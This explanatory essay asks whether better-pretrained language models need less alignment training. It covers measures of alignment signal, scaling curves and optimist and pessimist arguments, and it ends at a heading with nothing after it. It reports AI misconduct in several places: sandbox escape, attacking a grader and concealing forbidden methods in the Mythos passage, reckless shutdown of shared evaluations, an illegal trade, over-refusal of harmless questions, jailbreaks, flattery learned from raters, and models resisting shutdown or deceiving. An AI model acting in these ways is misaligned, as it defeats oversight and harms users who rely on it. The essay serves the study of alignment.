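# Do more capable language models need less alignment training?

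## What alignment signal is and how a falling need would show

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which companies train in two phases. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and in the process it learns grammar, facts and some coding skill. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the text predictor into something that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

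Researchers disagree about whether better pretraining reduces the need for post-training. On the falling-need view, a well-pretrained model already represents much of what people want from it, so fewer examples and weaker supervision are enough. On the new-behaviour view, post-training must still teach much that pretraining does not. On the growing-demand view, models may become easier to teach, but the standard they must meet will rise faster as they grow more capable and more people rely on them. Testing these views against experiments first requires deciding how to measure the need for post-training and what would count as a fall in it.

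### From text predictor to assistant

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model family of the same name on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text. This was followed by 100 billion tokens of more specialised material, then another 50 or 100 billion so that the models could handle longer documents.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model with a post-trained one on a single prompt, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both models name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009, while Tülu 3 405B, the post-trained model, adds Bush's dates in office and stops.

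Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first in post-training. It keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired responses. Developers add markers to each conversation to show who is speaking, and they normally score the model only on the response, so it learns to write replies rather than questions. Lambert says about a million prompts is a good working amount, with returns diminishing quickly beyond that.

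The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt, people judge which are better, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model usually gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

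Since late 2024, many developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book about this stage, lists the typical checks: whether a maths answer matches the reference answer, whether code passes its tests, and whether an agent found the requested fact.

Even small models get a lot of alignment signal. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows the open recipe for a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model and lists 861,812 SFT examples, 371,767 preference pairs, and reinforcement learning on 29,689 prompts and then 7,499, or about 1.27 million items in total. These counts record what the developer used, so they don't show how much the model needed.

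### Counting the signal

Alignment signal is information, supplied during or after pretraining, about how a model is meant to behave. It includes demonstrations, preference labels, reward scores, instructions in a prompt, and pretraining text that shapes behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that what the training text says about AI can make a model better or worse behaved. Anyone who counts only post-training data could therefore report a fall in alignment signal when developers had just moved it into pretraining.

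The number of examples is the obvious measure of alignment signal, but it doesn't account for how long the examples are or how often they are repeated. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) used four customer datasets whose responses differed in length by a factor of about 20, so 5,000 examples from one contained far more tokens than 5,000 from another. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), one pass over 6,400 worked solutions gave an average accuracy of 10.6%, while sixteen passes over 400 of them, the same amount of training, gave 26.1%. The second run would count as needing less if measured in distinct examples, but not if measured in training steps.

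Label quality is a separate matter, since labels can come from experts, hurried contractors or another model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that model-written preferences are cheap to scale but may inherit the biases of the judge. Using a model as the source also makes it harder to count how much alignment signal was used. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model and no new human labels in its RLHF stage, so a count of new annotations would put that stage at zero, even though the reward model carries over judgements from its own training.

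One can also measure signal in bits. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) do this in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define task complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model's weights. They found a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, that takes Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on grade-school maths problems. This measure puts prompts, datasets and changes to the weights on one scale, but it is harder to use for comparing models because the method compresses the examples with the model itself. A better predictor compresses the same thousand examples into fewer bits, so the count can fall even when people do the same amount of work to write them.

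### Three claims and their tests

"Larger models need less alignment training" can mean that a larger model behaves better on the same data, that it reaches a fixed standard with fewer examples, or that it reaches that standard with worse labels. Testing each claim requires a different experiment.

Researchers can test for better behaviour on the same data by giving models of several sizes an identical set of examples and scoring them all. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) came close to the ideal design. It gave models of up to 52 billion parameters the same prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, and tested how often each model favoured the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses. The prompt helped, and the larger models did better with it. The larger models also scored somewhat higher without the prompt,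 so without that control, general competence would be mistaken for a response to the alignment signal. The control also changes the conclusion about toxic language, because unprompted toxicity rose with model size, and on toxic inputs the prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models.

An experiment like that fixes the amount of signal, so it cannot show how little would have been enough. Testing whether more capable models need fewer examples requires training each model on several amounts of data, plotting a curve for each, and finding where it crosses the chosen standard. Pretraining researchers have done this for years. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a very large model needed almost 100 times less data than the smallest to reach the same level of performance. In post-training, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning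 Post-Training*, used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models learned more from the same data, though the improvement tapered beyond 32 billion. Both studies compared models by size, and they measured prediction error on text and accuracy on maths problems rather than conduct.

These two claims are closely related. If the larger model scores higher at every amount of data, and both models' scores rise with more data, then the larger model must also reach any given standard with less data. A higher score at a single amount shows only that the larger model needs no more than that amount to match the smaller model's score there. It doesn't show how much less the larger model needs, or whether it would also need less data to reach a higher standard.

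Testing the claim about worse labels requires a different experiment. One could swap a growing share of the preference labels, or take labels from weaker and weaker models, and find the worst labels with which each model size still reaches the standard. In the repetition study, more examples did not make up for a weaker teacher, which hints that label quality needs its own test. With sixteen passes over solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter teacher, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. With solutions from a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, the same increase raised it only from 20.6% to 20.8%. Because that comparison varied the teacher, it leaves open whether a more capable student would tolerate the weak teacher better. Researchers study that question with a measure called performance gap recovered.

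All three claims are about differences between models, so a result from one model size can't test any of them. If a thousand examples turn a large model into a good assistant, a model a tenth of the size might have become one with the same examples. Results like the large model's are the basis for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment training mostly teaches format and style. Lambert's companion exercises make it plausible that a smaller model could do the same. In one, a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 base model is fine-tuned on a small human-written dataset, and within a few hundred training steps it stops rambling and gives concise answers that end where they should.

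Model size is also only a proxy for capability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fitted curves of score against number of examples for several model families. On their curves for grade-school maths, 1,000 examples bring Llama-2 7B to about 15% and the newer Llama-3 8B, which is nearly the same size, to about 48%. Better pretraining probably accounts for most of the gap, though some may come from maths-like text in the newer model's training data rather than a more general improvement.

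### Two invented curves

These matters are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a small model trained on D examples scores 20 × D^0.10 per cent on a behaviour test, and a large model trained on the same number scores 25 × D^0.12 per cent.

| Examples (invented) | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.7% | 43.4% |
| 1,000 | 39.9% | 57.3% |
| 10,000 | 50.2% | 75.5% |

If the standard is 50%, the small model needs D = (50/20)^(1/0.10), or about 9,500 examples, and the large one needs (50/25)^(1/0.12), or about 320. By this measure the need has fallen by a factor of about 30. But going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds about 10 points to the small model and 18 to the large one, so the developer of the large model has more reason to collect extra data.

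A larger model can need fewer examples to reach a fixed standard and still gain more from extra data. Growing post-training datasets at AI companies therefore do not refute the falling-need view, and a striking result with 320 examples does not show that the other 9,680 would be wasted. The standard may also change. If people expect 75% from the large model because it does more important work, it needs about 9,500 examples, which is as many as the small model needed for 50%, so the reduction in data disappears.

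The invented curves eventually pass 100%, so they shouldn't be extrapolated far. Within the range of the data, Raghavendra and colleagues' fits have the same form, and one pair behaves like the example. For following instructions with several constraints, their curves imply that Llama-3 8B needs about 2,800 examples to reach 60%, and Llama-3 70B about 230. They also imply that going from 500 to 5,000 examples adds roughly 10 points for the 8B model and 14 for the 70B. The 70B curve is based on few training runs, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

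Whether larger models appear to gain less from extra data also depends on whether the gain is measured in proportional or absolute terms. O'Neill and colleagues tripled the examples from 5,000 to 15,000 for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and measured prediction error on held-out responses. The error fell by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another, with hardly any difference between sizes. Because the larger models started with less error, the same proportional drop was a smaller absolute gain for them.

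### Which behaviour the signal is for

How much signal a model needs also depends on what it has to learn. It needs the least to learn the right format, which means replying to the question, keeping to the expected layout and then stopping. Raghavendra and colleagues found that format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more.

A well-written response can still fail to follow instructions. A user might ask for a bulleted list about a named industry, for senior executives, that follows a set of advertising rules, and the response might miss two of those constraints. Tests of instruction following check each constraint separately.

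A model can fail at refusal by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant to decline politely when someone asks for help building a bomb, and ideally to recognise the same request in disguise. An example of the second failure is the post-trained Llama-3 8B, which Raghavendra and colleagues left out of one experiment because it persistently refused questions about events after its training data ended. Anyone counting the examples needed to teach refusal therefore has to specify both how many harmful requests the model may answer and how many harmless ones it may refuse.

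The most demanding behaviour is acting well in long tasks with tools, where a model edits files, runs commands and reads the results over many steps. A program can check whether the final code passes its tests, but that check does not cover whether the model deleted something it should have left alone along the way. Developers cannot count on training in one area to carry over to another. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on maths brought only marginal gains in coding and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Longer tasks also give a model more chances to lapse. If it behaves acceptably at 99 steps out of 100, and its lapses are independent, it gets through a fifty-step task without one only about 60% of the time.

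## The case that better pretraining leaves less to teach

The view that more capable models need less alignment training is older than ChatGPT. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, set out an early version in *Alignment By Default* (2020), and several later writers built on it. He asked what would happen if developers kept training larger systems by whatever methods seemed to work, with no breakthrough in alignment. He estimated about a 10% chance that the systems would turn out aligned anyway.

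He argues that a system trained only to predict the world forms a concept of human values along the way, and that further training on data about what people want then gets it to act on the concept it already has.

### Concepts that many learners share

Wentworth begins by distinguishing between a model containing information and someone being able to point to that information in the model. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so in a sense it would contain all there is to know about their values. But nobody could pick those values out and use them as a goal without a rule for finding them among the molecules. Finding the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest would also require such a rule.

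In many neural networks trained for prediction, a concept like "tree" corresponds to one neuron, or to one direction in the activity of a few neurons, though nobody designed the networks that way. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises whatever about a thing matters for predicting the rest of the world. The random motion of the air makes the distant effects of a tree's exact molecular positions unpredictable. A learner with limited computing power can't track the molecules anyway, so it is better off keeping only the summary.

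Which information matters at a distance depends mostly on the world, so different learners should arrive at similar summaries. One commenter on the essay pointed out that human brains and image-recognition networks both have a concept of a tree, while neither has one that covers only heads and thumbs. The commenter thought the learner matters too, because it needs a built-in tendency to look for patterns that recur and that stay together in space and time, which brains have and future systems probably will.

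Wentworth argued that "human" is a natural abstraction and that values are part of that concept, much as a branching pattern is part of the concept of a tree. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He later clarified in the comments that he was confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more across cultures. A system that shares people's concept of a person still has to learn what they want for that person, and this takes little teaching only if those wants are simple to describe in terms of the shared concepts.

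### From the concept to the conduct

Any data about what people want is an imperfect proxy for what they want. If raters approve answers that look right, a system that fits their ratings perfectly will produce answers that look right, whether or not they are. Wentworth's solution depends on the ratings being noisy. Noisy ratings are consistent both with human values and with an exact model of the raters' habits. The pretrained system already has a simple representation of the values, so using it is the easy way to score well. With enough noise, training never leads the system to model the raters instead, even though doing so would score slightly better.

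The data therefore has to be good enough to point to human values without revealing how people collected it. Wentworth warned that such data may not exist. He gave this stage a 10–20% chance of working if the first stage did. Multiplying by the first stage's 70% chance gives 7–14%, which matches his overall estimate of about 10% for the short term. He guessed maybe half that for the long term. He thought deception was the most likely failure, because developers who keep the systems that seem to behave well will also keep some that only appear to.

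Wentworth's argument implies that extra alignment data can do harm, though he doesn't draw that conclusion himself. With enough ratings, the noise averages out and the model can start to learn the raters' habits. This is a stronger claim than that a small amount of data is enough.

A reviewer in the comments restated the argument in terms of learning theory, and came closer than Wentworth had to the view that more capable models need less alignment training. Suppose a system receives a constant stream of observations and only an occasional label. It needs many labels to learn a rule that is complicated when written in terms of raw observations, but few if the rule is short when written in terms of concepts it has already learned from those observations. Pretraining could then reduce the number of examples needed to learn human values, or give better results from the same number. The reviewer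 was confident that someone could make this argument rigorous, but added that the number of examples needed can't fall to zero.

### How many labels pick out a concept

A simple calculation shows why this could save so much data. Suppose the behaviour a developer wants matches one of K equally likely concepts in the model, and each yes-or-no label rules out half of the remaining concepts. After n labels, K/2ⁿ concepts remain, so it takes log₂ K labels to narrow them to one. That is 10 labels for 1,024 concepts and 27 for 100 million.

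The candidates needn't be equally likely. If the pretrained model gives the intended concept probability p, identifying it takes −log₂ p bits. At p = 1/8 that is 3 bits, which three well-chosen labels can supply. Each label eliminates half of the remaining probability, so the concept's probability rises from 1/8 to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. A commenter on Wentworth's essay gave the example of someone who doesn't speak your language pointing to two power outlets in turn. You assume they mean power outlets, and it doesn't occur to you that they might mean places to keep a screwdriver away from. Two examples are enough because one concept is so much more prominent than the others.

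Pretraining can thus help by supplying the concepts and by favouring the right one. Supplying the concepts could reduce the number of labels needed by far more. If describing the intended behaviour from scratch took 10,000 bits (an invented figure), a learner with no relevant concepts would need at least 10,000 yes-or-no labels. A model that already had the behaviour among 1,024 equally likely candidates would need 10. If the model instead gave the intended behaviour a probability of 1/8 from the start, it would need only 3.

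The calculation depends on several assumptions, including that the model contains the intended concept. If it doesn't, training will select whichever available concept best fits the labels, and nothing in the training data will reveal the mistake.

The intended concept also has to be salient, and greater capability could help or hurt. A more capable model has more concepts, including a more accurate one of how raters behave. If the list grows from 1,024 equally likely candidates to 4,096, the number of labels needed to identify the intended one rises from 10 to 12. Better pretraining reduces that number only if it makes the intended concept more likely relative to its rivals. Showing that larger models represent human values more accurately wouldn't establish this, because they may also represent the rivals more accurately.

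Next, the labels have to separate the intended concept from those rivals. Developers rarely know which example would rule out half the candidates. If each label has a 50% chance of eliminating each rival, developers need around 17 labels to be about 99% sure of the intended concept when all 1,024 candidates start out equally likely, and around 10 when the intended concept starts with a probability of 1/8. Some rivals are far harder to eliminate. Helping a user and pleasing a user call for the same reply in most conversations. If they differ in one conversation in a thousand, a developer who picks conversations at random needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one where they differ. A stronger model doesn't change that figure, though it may start out favouring one of the two.

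Finally, the labels have to be correct, or at least wrong only at random. A label that is wrong 10% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, so at least 19 labels are needed instead of 10. At a 25% error rate, the number rises to about 53. Random errors only increase the number of labels needed, but consistent errors change what the model learns. If raters reliably prefer flattery, their labels teach the model to flatter, and adding more labels makes that result more certain.

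This measures only how much information it takes to identify a concept, and leaves open whether training makes the model act on it. Real training also doesn't work by eliminating candidates one by one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' program for grade-school maths took thousands of bits, and although solving maths problems is different from behaving well, ten bits is best read as an idealised minimum.

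### Arguments from human text

Wentworth was writing about predictive systems in general. Leo Gao's *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (2021) applies the argument to text. A system could predict Wikipedia articles from correlations between words, from a model of the people who write them and the things they describe, or, in principle, by simulating every particle on Earth. For Wikipedia alone, using word correlations takes the fewest resources. If tweets are added, the word-level system has to learn them almost from scratch, while the system that models people can reuse most of what it has learned. As developers add books, images and scientific data, the resources needed to model the text itself grow much faster than those needed to model people, so using human-level concepts eventually takes fewer resources.

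Gao didn't think this was sure to happen. The usual training objective rewards grammar and vocabulary long before it rewards logic, so a model might spend most of its capacity memorising town names and typing errors. He also gave the plan to extract a usable measure of human values from a large model only about a 10% chance of working. But he made a useful addition to Wentworth's argument: developers can make a concept more natural by changing the pretraining data, instead of hoping it already is. Gao also cited the finding that larger models learn more from each pretraining example, though this was measured on predicting text.

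*Simulators increase the likelihood of alignment by default* (2023) raises the estimated odds of alignment by default from 10% to about 30%, because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Wentworth had imagined a reasoning system that uses a separate model of the world. Such a system could adopt any concept in that model as its goal, and "trees" is at least as natural a concept as "human values". In a chatbot, by contrast, most of the thinking takes place inside the text predictor, which can imitate many kinds of character. RLHF trains it to keep imitating a helpful one. It produces a kind of character more readily if that kind wrote or appeared in more of the training text. Human text contains many people who act on ordinary human values and hardly anyone who aims to maximise the number of trees.

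This gives a reason to expect a favourable starting probability, which the natural abstraction argument did not. If one in eight of the characters who might plausibly answer a user's question is honest and helpful, picking out such a character takes 3 bits of information. Another post, *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, adds that traditional reinforcement learning usually starts with a fixed goal and then builds a model of the world to achieve it, whereas a character produced by a language model takes on its goals within an approximate picture of human values that the model already has.

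The 2023 post leaves open whether characters with human values are more likely than others. It suggests testing this by having a base model continue a description of a character with several possible goals, then counting which goals appear. It also leaves open whether the predictor might itself become an agent, with aims that came from predicting text and are unrelated to the characters. A commenter added that the training data contains no examples of well-behaved superhuman intelligence. If good conduct is easy to teach because it is common in human text, that advantage should disappear for kinds of conduct the text doesn't contain.

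### Judging and doing

Another argument for the view is that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and small children know what they want well before they can get it. A cautious judge can also treat anything doubtful as bad, whereas an agent trying to accomplish something has to take some risks. People discuss what is good and bad all the time, so a model trained on their writing should learn to judge with almost no extra training. On this account, values generalise further than capabilities do, which reverses a well-known argument for pessimism.

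Supporters point to the reward models in RLHF, which often consist of a small layer added to a language model. This is decent evidence that the language model already represents much of what raters respond to, because a small layer couldn't work that out by itself. It is weaker evidence about how much training is needed, since even a small layer may take hundreds of thousands of comparisons to train well. A reward model that scores ordinary answers correctly can also fail on answers that another model has optimised to score highly. Even supporters acknowledge this risk when the model being trained is much more powerful than the reward model.

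### Arguments from how chatbots behave

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, argues mainly from how recent models behave. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he says that models learn good and bad in pretraining and that training on values quickly pushes them into a "good attractor". An attractor is a state that nearby states move towards, so developers would only have to get a model close to it. He expects greater capability to reduce misbehaviour, and proposes using each aligned model to help supervise the next.

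In one test he cites, a trading agent built on ChatGPT makes an illegal trade after a colleague tells it that everyone is counting on it. He reads this as a subordinate guessing what the boss wants. The rate of such behaviour fell to almost 0% when the instructions clearly discouraged it and rose to almost 100% when they clearly encouraged it, which suggests that a sentence or two of instruction was enough. The test doesn't show that a weaker model would have needed more. And a model that misbehaves nearly 100% of the time when encouraged to has learned to follow instructions, which is only part of behaving well.

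Garriga-Alonso's evidence on scale comes from FAR AI, a safety research organisation that studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to jailbreak. With adversarial training, which trains the model on such attacks, larger models learned more from each example. This directly supports the claim that larger models need fewer examples, though only for one behaviour. But attacks improved faster than the training did, which raised the amount of robustness required, and Garriga-Alonso calls the result "basically a wash". Larger models might still give defenders the advantage in the long run.

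*Alignment By Default?*, a 2026 essay by Harry Law for the Cosmos Institute, argues that a model can't learn language without learning norms. A promise commits the speaker, an accusation calls for an answer, and an excuse implies that a standard exists. A system that predicts text well has to represent these relations. Law calls the result a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable answer. He thinks post-training mostly selects from this prior. A base model will write helpful or unhelpful text depending on its prompt, and post-training makes the helpful kind the default.

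He cites as evidence a March 2026 comparison of how well base models and their post-trained versions predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games of several rounds, where people reward and punish one another, the base models predicted better by nearly 10 to 1. In single-round games the post-trained versions did better. This fits the idea that pretraining captures a broad range of human conduct and post-training narrows it, but a model that can predict retaliation is not necessarily disposed to act well.

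Law concedes this when he says models inherit "all of us". He discusses Mythos, a model that Anthropic described in April 2026 as its most capable and most aligned to date. In testing, it broke out of a restricted environment, attacked a program that was grading its work, and in rare cases reached an answer by a forbidden method, then redid the problem by a permitted one to avoid detection. Law compares this behaviour to the shortcuts a person takes under pressure, and he may be right. If so, human text also makes corner-cutting and concealment prominent, and these are the competing behaviours that labels have to rule out. He also accepts that further training can remove good behaviour with surprisingly little data. We would expect this if post-training only selects among existing behaviours, because a few examples could then select a bad one.

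*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further, saying that ten years ago nobody could convey to a computer both what people's words mean and what people actually want, but that this is now possible. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how much training is needed or whether that amount is falling.

### Which claims the authors make

These arguments often appear together, but they support different claims about alignment signal.

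| Source | Better behaviour on the same data | Fewer examples for a fixed standard | Worse labels are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | No claim | Readers infer it | Claims it, within limits |
| Wentworth's reviewer | Claims it | Claims it | Only implies it |
| Gao | Only implies it | Claims it for pretraining | No claim |
| *Simulators* | Only implies it | Only implies it | Only implies it |
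| Garriga-Alonso | Claims it | Cites it for jailbreaks | Only implies it |
| Law | Claims it | Readers infer it | No claim |

Wentworth and his reviewer compare learning with pretraining to learning without it, so neither says that the need keeps falling as pretraining improves. It could fall steeply once, when a model first acquires the relevant concepts, and then level off. Law, by contrast, expects alignment to deepen as models grow, with some gains coming "for free" from richer pretraining. The argument that judging is easier than doing is not about any of the three, though readers often take it as support for needing fewer examples.

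### What the view predicts

Law names two findings that would refute him. One is that base models don't become more or less human-like depending on how a prompt frames the situation. The other is that developers can align an agent that has never seen human language, demonstrations or feedback as easily as they align a language model. Both would test whether pretraining contributes to alignment at all, and neither involves making the model larger. If the need falls as models improve, there should be other signs:

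- Models with better pretraining reach the same standard of conduct with fewer examples, and the saving shows up in honesty and refusals as well as in format.
- A short instruction or a few examples in a prompt does more for a larger base model, because the prompt only has to indicate a behaviour the model can already produce.
- Random errors in the labels do less damage as models improve. Consistent errors should still do damage, and may do more if the model gets better at learning what the raters like.
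- Training on a narrow set of situations carries over to others, since the examples point to a general concept. A model taught to admit mistakes in coding should also admit them in medicine.
- The savings are largest for conduct that people have written about at length. They should be smaller for situations only an AI faces, such as working alongside thousands of copies of itself.
- Small amounts of bad data can undo good behaviour, for the same reason that small amounts of good data can produce it.

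The prediction that models with better pretraining need fewer examples is the most important and the easiest to test badly, because newer models have often seen chatbot conversations during pretraining. A fair test would have to remove that text or give every model the same amount of it. If models with much better pretraining still needed as many examples as weaker ones to reach the same standard on some behaviour, the view would be wrong about that behaviour, even if the models represented human values well.

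## The case that the need stays or grows

Researchers who doubt that more capable models need less alignment training question what large models learn from a few examples. They seldom dispute that the models learn quickly from them.

### Work that nobody writes down

Programmers usually publish a bug fix, but rarely the commands, error messages and wrong guesses that came before it. Companies now want models to do this kind of work, and the new-behaviour view starts from the observation that little of it is written down.

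Developers of such models describe the same gap. *MidTool* (2026), a paper on preparing models to use tools, says that many web pages, PDFs and code files explain what a tool does without showing anyone using it. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) calls long records of reasoning, planning and interaction "extremely scarce", and says planning is hard to learn from existing data.

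*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an version of the base model it is named after that had trained heavily on reasoning but had seen no tool-use data. After both models received the same introductory training in acting as an agent, it did substantially worse than a competing Qwen base model on most agent tests. Adding tool-use records to pretraining closed much of the gap. Later reinforcement learning also ran more stably and reached a higher level.

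Both sides can cite this result. Once pretraining covered the skill, there was less left to teach in post-training, as the falling-need view predicts, but only because someone had first created the missing records. The LongCat team made some of its records from tutorials and other instructions, so ordinary text contains a good deal of the know-how. None of these comparisons tests whether a larger model would have needed fewer such records.

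Lambert makes a similar argument against the superficial alignment hypothesis in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post on his newsletter Interconnects. He accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat tests, but he calls the hypothesis wrong because those gains don't always extend to harder abilities. Reinforcement learning on maths problems can also change more than the format of a model's answers. It can get a base model with no other post-training to reason at length before it answers, which raises its scores on a wide range of reasoning tests.

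In the same post, though, he also argues that post-training mostly draws out behaviour the base model already has, so he doesn't hold the new-behaviour view without qualification. He compares the base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine, which the team keeps all season while it makes the car faster in other ways. New post-training raised the average score of OLMoE, a small open model, from 35 to 48 on a set of benchmarks, with most of its pretraining unchanged. He adds that reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths problems can do more than supervised training on millions of worked solutions.

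Lambert has since become more cautious. He writes in his book that this account will probably hold only for lighter training recipes, because reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing used for the leading models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spent 2.8 million GPU hours on pretraining the base model for R1 and 147,000 on reinforcement learning, so post-training was about 5% of the total. Lambert expects that share to rise.

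However, the amount of computation used in training is a poor measure of alignment signal. In this kind of training, much of the computation goes into generating attempts, and the checking program may return only a single bit for each, right or wrong. A company can also spend ten times as much on maths and coding without giving the model any new information about how to treat people.

Post-training now also covers more kinds of behaviour. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* starts from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022 with supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning. GLM-5, from February 2026, went through separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent work and general use. Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, learned from more than ten specialist teacher models.

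This argument applies to alignment only if human writing has too few examples of conduct as well as of skill. The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* describes a likely case. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model ended it in a way that also took down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Human writing contains plenty of advice against recklessness but few records of an agent applying that advice during a task on a shared server.

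Beren Millidge instead takes the struggles of AI agents as evidence that acting well in the world is much harder to learn than values are. He argues this in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the essay behind the argument that judging is easier than doing. On his account, the heavy training makes the model competent, and its sense of good and bad comes from pretraining. If someone described the evaluation incident to the model, it would probably call the shutdown careless, as Millidge would predict. But it shut the evaluations down anyway, so that judgement didn't control what it did. One incident can't show how common this is.

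### Why easy teaching may prove little

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about alignment, thinks the ease of teaching today's models is weak evidence about the systems that worry him. He expects some system will eventually generalise far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, much as people reached the moon without having evolved to build rockets. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and expects the good behaviour that training instilled to fail when it happens.

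He draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which at the time helped them reproduce. Their descendants became clever enough to reason about reproduction but didn't adopt it as their goal. They went on enjoying good food, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

Soares explains the difference with the idea of an attractor. The same logic and arithmetic apply everywhere, so almost any kind of training improves a system's thinking in similar ways and pushes it towards general competence. He calls the system's goals a "free parameter" and sees nothing comparable pulling them towards the ones its developers prefer. Competence may even undo earlier training. A system can achieve most goals more easily if it stays switched on, so a good planner has a reason to resist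 shutdown, even if it reliably accepted shutdown in tests.

This contradicts Garriga-Alonso, who thinks there is a "good attractor" for values.

A newer version of the pessimistic argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. On this view, larger models may come to need less data and generalise better from it, but only for capabilities, because mistaken beliefs tend to get corrected and mistaken values don't. If an agent has picked up a wrong idea about how a database stores dates, its code fails, so it investigates and drops the idea without a trainer's help. A slight preference for praise doesn't make its code fail, so the agent has no similar reason to investigate. If it ever does reflect on that preference, it will judge it by its existing values, which include the preference itself.

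Flawed training is also less of a problem for skills than for values. A badly designed exercise usually still teaches a model something useful, because being capable helps with almost any task, but badly designed lessons about values may teach the wrong ones. On this argument, a more sample-efficient model needs fewer examples for each correction, but people still have to notice what needs correcting.

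One answer is that a model could have the goal of holding the values its trainers intended, and would then look for its own errors. That might work, but the trainers would first have to instil that goal accurately enough for it to override the model's other goals.

Millidge answers Soares that a model learns values in pretraining with almost no extra effort and can apply them to new situations. Soares can accept most of this. His worry is whether the system will act on what it knows, so he says that a language model doing as well on moral questions as on other questions is not much evidence either way. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that partly plans and partly acts on learned habit. They disagree mainly about how readily a model's understanding of values will come to govern what it does.

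The evolution analogy seems weaker for language models than for the systems Soares had in mind. Apes had no concept of reproductive fitness when their drives evolved, so those drives could not be aimed at it. A language model may well have a concept of human values before alignment training begins. Developers can also foresee problems and change the training, which natural selection could not do, as Soares acknowledges. But the training could still base the model's conduct on something that matches human values only in familiar cases, and needing few training examples wouldn't show whether this had happened.

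Experiments on model size are hard to interpret for the same reason. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al.) found that modest interventions such as a prompt helped larger models more. A forum user who linked to the paper took this as evidence that stronger models represent human values better and that a few well-chosen training updates can connect those values to what the model writes. A commenter objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, would confidently have predicted the same result, as would the commenter.

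The objection is that a result both sides expected barely favours either. If optimists had given the result a 95% chance and pessimists 90%, seeing it should multiply the odds in the optimists' favour by only about 1.06 (0.95/0.90). The post's author conceded that the result needn't change a pessimist's mind, but still counted it as weak evidence that ordinary training can reach a model's representation of values.

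Soares put a version of this prediction in writing beforehand, saying that systems will get better on various alignment measures before the sharp left turn and that this will create a false sense of security. He compares this improvement to chimps being better than squirrels at learning from human cues, which tells us little about what an enhanced chimp would want. He concedes that sceptics of his view are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could watching systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify those thresholds in advance.

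*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes a milder version of the argument. People can still understand what current models do by reading the transcripts, even if they need help with the long ones. The hard part is making sure a model behaves well where nobody can check. Most of the evidence that alignment takes little training comes from behavior that people could check.

### One deciding case in a thousand

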